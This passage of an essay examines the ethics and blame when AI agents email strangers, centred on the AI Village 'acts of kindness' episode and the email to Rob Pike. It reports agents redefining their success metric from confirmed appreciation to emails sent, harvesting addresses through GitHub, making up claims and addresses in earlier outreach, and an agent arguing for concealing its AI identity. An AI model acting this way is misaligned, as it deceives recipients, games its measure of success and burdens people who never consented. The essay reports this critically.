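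AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) describes how the project's co-creator, Adam Binksmith, asked ten agents on 22 December to spend the week being kind to a variety of people in as many ways as they could. An act would count only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it. The account is the project's own and was written by a Claude model, and the page warns that it might contain inaccuracies. On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 thanked 11 software developers by email and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 emails. The count of "verified acts" reached 118 by Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day. The recipients included Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li.

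The agents had switched from counting pleased recipients to counting sent emails. They checked that they had clicked "send", that Gmail displayed "Message sent", and that the sent folder contained one more email. At least one recipient, who runs a chair-caning business, replied warmly, but most didn't reply.

In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) used the project's logs to reconstruct how Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and UTF-8, the standard text encoding on the internet. The model got his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It sent the message about six minutes later, having written to two other famous programmers in the previous half hour. The email thanked Pike for his software and his books, and for showing that good solutions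 come from "removing complexity rather than adding it". It bore the model's name and ended with a notice that he was dealing with an AI system whose conversations are public by default.

Pike responded on the social network Bluesky with a string of curses and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." He objected to the AI industry's spending and its effect on the planet, and to its machines thanking him for simpler software. Dan Abramov, another programmer, told the agents that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked them to confirm that they had discussed this. Guido van Rossum, who created the language Python, replied, "Stop."

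Binksmith then told the agents not to email anybody who hadn't contacted them first. When they turned to contributing to strangers' software projects, he ruled that out too. They spent the rest of the day writing guidelines on consent and building a website where people could ask for help. He admitted that the change should probably have come sooner, when agents emailed organizations during an earlier goal. Tekofsky had described that episode in November in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of them containing false claims. For example, the charity Heifer International had turned down a tool the agents built, but the agents later claimed in emails that the charity was using it. Only a few dozen of the 300 emails reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

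A rule in a prompt is weak protection, but Willison came to accept that some prompting was necessary because an agent with a browser can open a new email account if it loses the old one. The project later added a stronger check, which Binksmith describes in *How the AI Village works*. Agents must now ask a human to approve the recipient and content of any outreach. Because the agents often overestimated or ignored the value to the recipient, the organizers approve only messages that offer "substantial value". Agents may still reply without approval to people who write to them.

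### Whether a kind message can wrong someone

Binksmith was right that the emails had wasted very little time. Even 300 emails at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours in total. If the emails wronged anyone, lost time can be only a small part of the wrong.

In a Hacker News discussion of the email to Rob Pike, a commenter named davorak argued that it wasn't a thank-you email, because "no one decided to say thank you to Rob Pike". This seems to identify what was missing. A thank-you note from a stranger is pleasant because somebody felt grateful and took the trouble to write, but the organizers had asked for kindness in general, and no human had thought about Pike in particular. Davorak was replying to a commenter who had asked how a thank-you email could affect anyone "without consent" and pointed out that relatives send plenty of meaningless emails. Many other people also saw nothing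 wrong with the email.

A message with no feeling behind it is worthless, but that alone doesn't wrong the recipient. Companies send birthday greetings like this, and most people just delete them. The AI Village emails were worse because the organizers used the recipients to test AI models. The recipients' appreciation was supposed to be the score, and nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part. Willison objects on similar grounds: he thinks the experiment is an interesting test of the models, but that only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time.

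On this view, a kind message can wrong its recipient, though a single one does so only very slightly. Most of the wrong is in setting up a process that will write to hundreds of people without anyone considering whether they would welcome it. Someone who sincerely wants to thank one retired teacher does nothing wrong by having an agent write the message. A second email to van Rossum after he wrote "Stop" would clearly have wronged him, however generous it was. Pike's anger is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it was about the AI industry, and he might have been nearly as angry if a person had approved the email.

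### The responsibility gap

The organizers didn't choose Pike, and they couldn't have predicted that an agent would. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that it can be unjust to hold anyone responsible in cases like this. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. This works well for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible as long as the machine does what the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

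A machine that learns while in use fits neither description. Matthias gives the example of an elevator that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, who then misses an important meeting. The operator didn't command this, and the manufacturer couldn't foresee it, because the elevator had changed its own settings since installation and such a system has to make some errors to learn. Matthias also discusses software agents, which act where their makers may not notice a fault until much later. He thinks society won't give up such machines, so it faces a growing number of harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

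The unprompted email looks like a good example, because the user never asked for it and the developer had never heard of the recipient. Unlike the elevator, most of today's language models don't change their internal settings while in use, but an agent's saved notes and the mail it reads can make its behavior just as hard to predict.

People who deny that there is a gap usually answer that someone can be responsible for deciding to put a machine to work without controlling each of its actions. A person who lets a dog run loose in a park can be blamed if it bites someone, even though they couldn't predict whom it would bite. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. In another footnote he dismisses statistics, because knowing how often elevators perform well doesn't rule out an error. But a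 person needs to know roughly how often a machine goes wrong to decide responsibly whether to use it. After November, the AI Village organizers knew that their agents wrote to strangers when given an open goal, so they could be responsible for the email to Pike without having foreseen it.

This reply works less well the first time something happens. If an agent that has only ever sorted mail writes to a stranger, and neither its user nor its developer had any reason to expect it, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Such cases aren't unusual, and Matthias himself mentions a Mars vehicle lost through nobody's fault. But society absorbs that loss, while the burden of an unsolicited email falls on the stranger who received it.

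Even when no one is to blame for a message, someone can owe the recipient a response. A guest who accidentally breaks a vase still apologizes and offers to help clean up, and a host would think badly of a guest who said only that it was an accident. Similarly, an agent's user can explain what happened, apologize and stop it from happening again. The gap in responsibility therefore seems real but small. It concerns blame for the first time an agent does something unexpected, and it closes once somebody knows what the agent does.

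### The nearest human

People can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person in an automated system who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

Elish's main examples are accidents. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, but they had no direct reading of a crucial water level in the control room, and managers had ignored a recurring fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognize her, and the Volvo's own automatic braking didn't work while Uber's software was driving. Public attention soon moved to the safety driver,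 who had been looking down and was the one facing possible criminal charges.

The user of a personal agent is an obvious candidate for this role, because the message comes in the user's name. Chatbots Behaving Badly reports that Matt Robb's account got a negative rating after Muse told a buyer that Robb was at home. Approval settings can make the problem worse. Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal to have the driver confirm each automatic lane change, which kept the responsibility with the human while the car did the driving. A user who taps "approve" on the fortieth email of the evening is in a similar position, because the approval is evidence against them even though they may not have read the email.

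The comparison is limited because plant operators and safety drivers were employees doing a job that somebody else had designed, while most users choose an agent for their own benefit and can switch it off. It would be wrong to treat the designer who wanted 200 bakeries to read a pitch as a victim of the software. The nearest human also isn't always the one who gets the blame, because recipients blame whichever name they can see. The AI Village emails carried the name of a Claude model, so some people were furious with Anthropic, which had nothing to do with running the experiment.

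### How blame divides between user and developer

The user and the developer can both deserve a lot of blame for the same email, and neither becomes less blameworthy by pointing at the other. This differs from a lawsuit, where they may have to split a sum of money, so one pays less if the other pays more.

A user who gives an agent a vague goal is at fault if they should have realized that the agent would send messages to strangers. That is obvious with "Find me clients," but few people would expect "Help me get organized" to produce an email to anyone. The designer who asked for clients also knows things the developer doesn't, such as whether a particular bakery has just hired someone else, and gains if the pitch works. The designer therefore deserves most of the blame for the introduction emails.

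The developer is in a different position because it sees many users. A single designer may not realize that a thousand others gave the same instruction this week and that the same bakeries are getting all the mail. The developer can find this out, and it can make the agent ask, before it starts, how many people it may write to. Developers also know that people write vague goals, because they sell agents that work from vague goals. A developer that invites such instructions can't fairly put all the blame on the person who gave one.

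Email services made sending messages easy long before agents did, and nobody blames them for rude ones. A developer could fairly compare an agent to an email service if the agent only sends what its user has written to people its user has named, but not if it suggests whom to write to, because email services don't do that.

If the developer could have foreseen messages like the unprompted email and let the agent send them without asking, the developer bears most of the blame for it. But if the user finds the email in the sent folder and leaves the setting unchanged, the user bears some of the blame for the next one.

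The AI Village organizers alone were to blame. They wrote a goal that rewarded quantity and gave the agents working email accounts, a month after describing how a similar goal had gone wrong. They also did several things that other developers could copy. They published the logs that let Willison trace the email, stopped the outreach within about a day of the complaints, and eventually put a human in charge of approving any outreach.

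### Disclosure and consent

Recipients can't count on recognizing an agent's writing. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa et al., 2026) describes a system that imitates one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the author and the system at once and had to say which was which. They were right in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing. Twenty rounds about one person are too few to show that friends can't tell the difference, but strangers have even less evidence to judge by, because they don't know how the user normally writes.

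The case for telling recipients that an AI wrote the message is that people decide how to respond partly by who wrote to them. A baker may spend ten minutes on a considerate refusal because she imagines a young designer waiting for it. If only software will read her reply, the designer could easily have prevented that false impression. The investor Paul Graham said of emails that AI writes and founders sign, "It feels like being lied to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

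Graham's standard is too broad, because it would condemn someone who writes a letter and has software correct the grammar. It matters more to a recipient whether a person chose to write to them and read the message before it went out. Some software projects already apply a similar standard. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a tool for building websites, lets contributors use AI but requires them to read its output before asking anyone else to, and holds them fully accountable for it. By that standard, a person who can't speak and types words for a synthetic voice doesn't need to disclose the software. A user whose agent chose the recipient and wrote the email alone should make sure the email says so near the top, even though the law rarely requires this of a private user.

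Disclosing that a message comes from an AI agent may get it blocked. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published two unsolicited emails whose senders said they were AI agents. The sender of one complained that websites block bots whether or not they identify themselves, so that "every incentive in that design points toward concealment". Schneier allowed that a human might have been behind the emails, but the argument doesn't depend on who made it. If recipients throw away every labeled message, senders will stop labeling them. Even so, a sender who hides the label because recipients would refuse the message is admitting that the recipients don't want it.

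Disclosure doesn't replace consent. The email Pike received named the model as its sender and carried a clear notice, and he was angry partly *because* an AI had sent it. A label keeps recipients from being misled about who is writing, but it doesn't let them choose whether to get the message. It can still save them time. If a label in the subject line lets people dismiss a message in two seconds instead of 15, the 83,000 hours in the earlier example fall to about 11,000.

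Requiring actual consent before every first message would be too strict, since it would rule out job applications and tips to journalists. A sender can instead ask whether this person would probably be glad to get this message, and stop at the first refusal. AI Village's approval rule is close to this, but its agents judged poorly, which suggests that a human should make the judgment. The designer might have the agent research 200 bakeries, then email only the ten whose menus most need work, choosing them herself and reading each email before it goes out. This would take her perhaps half an hour.
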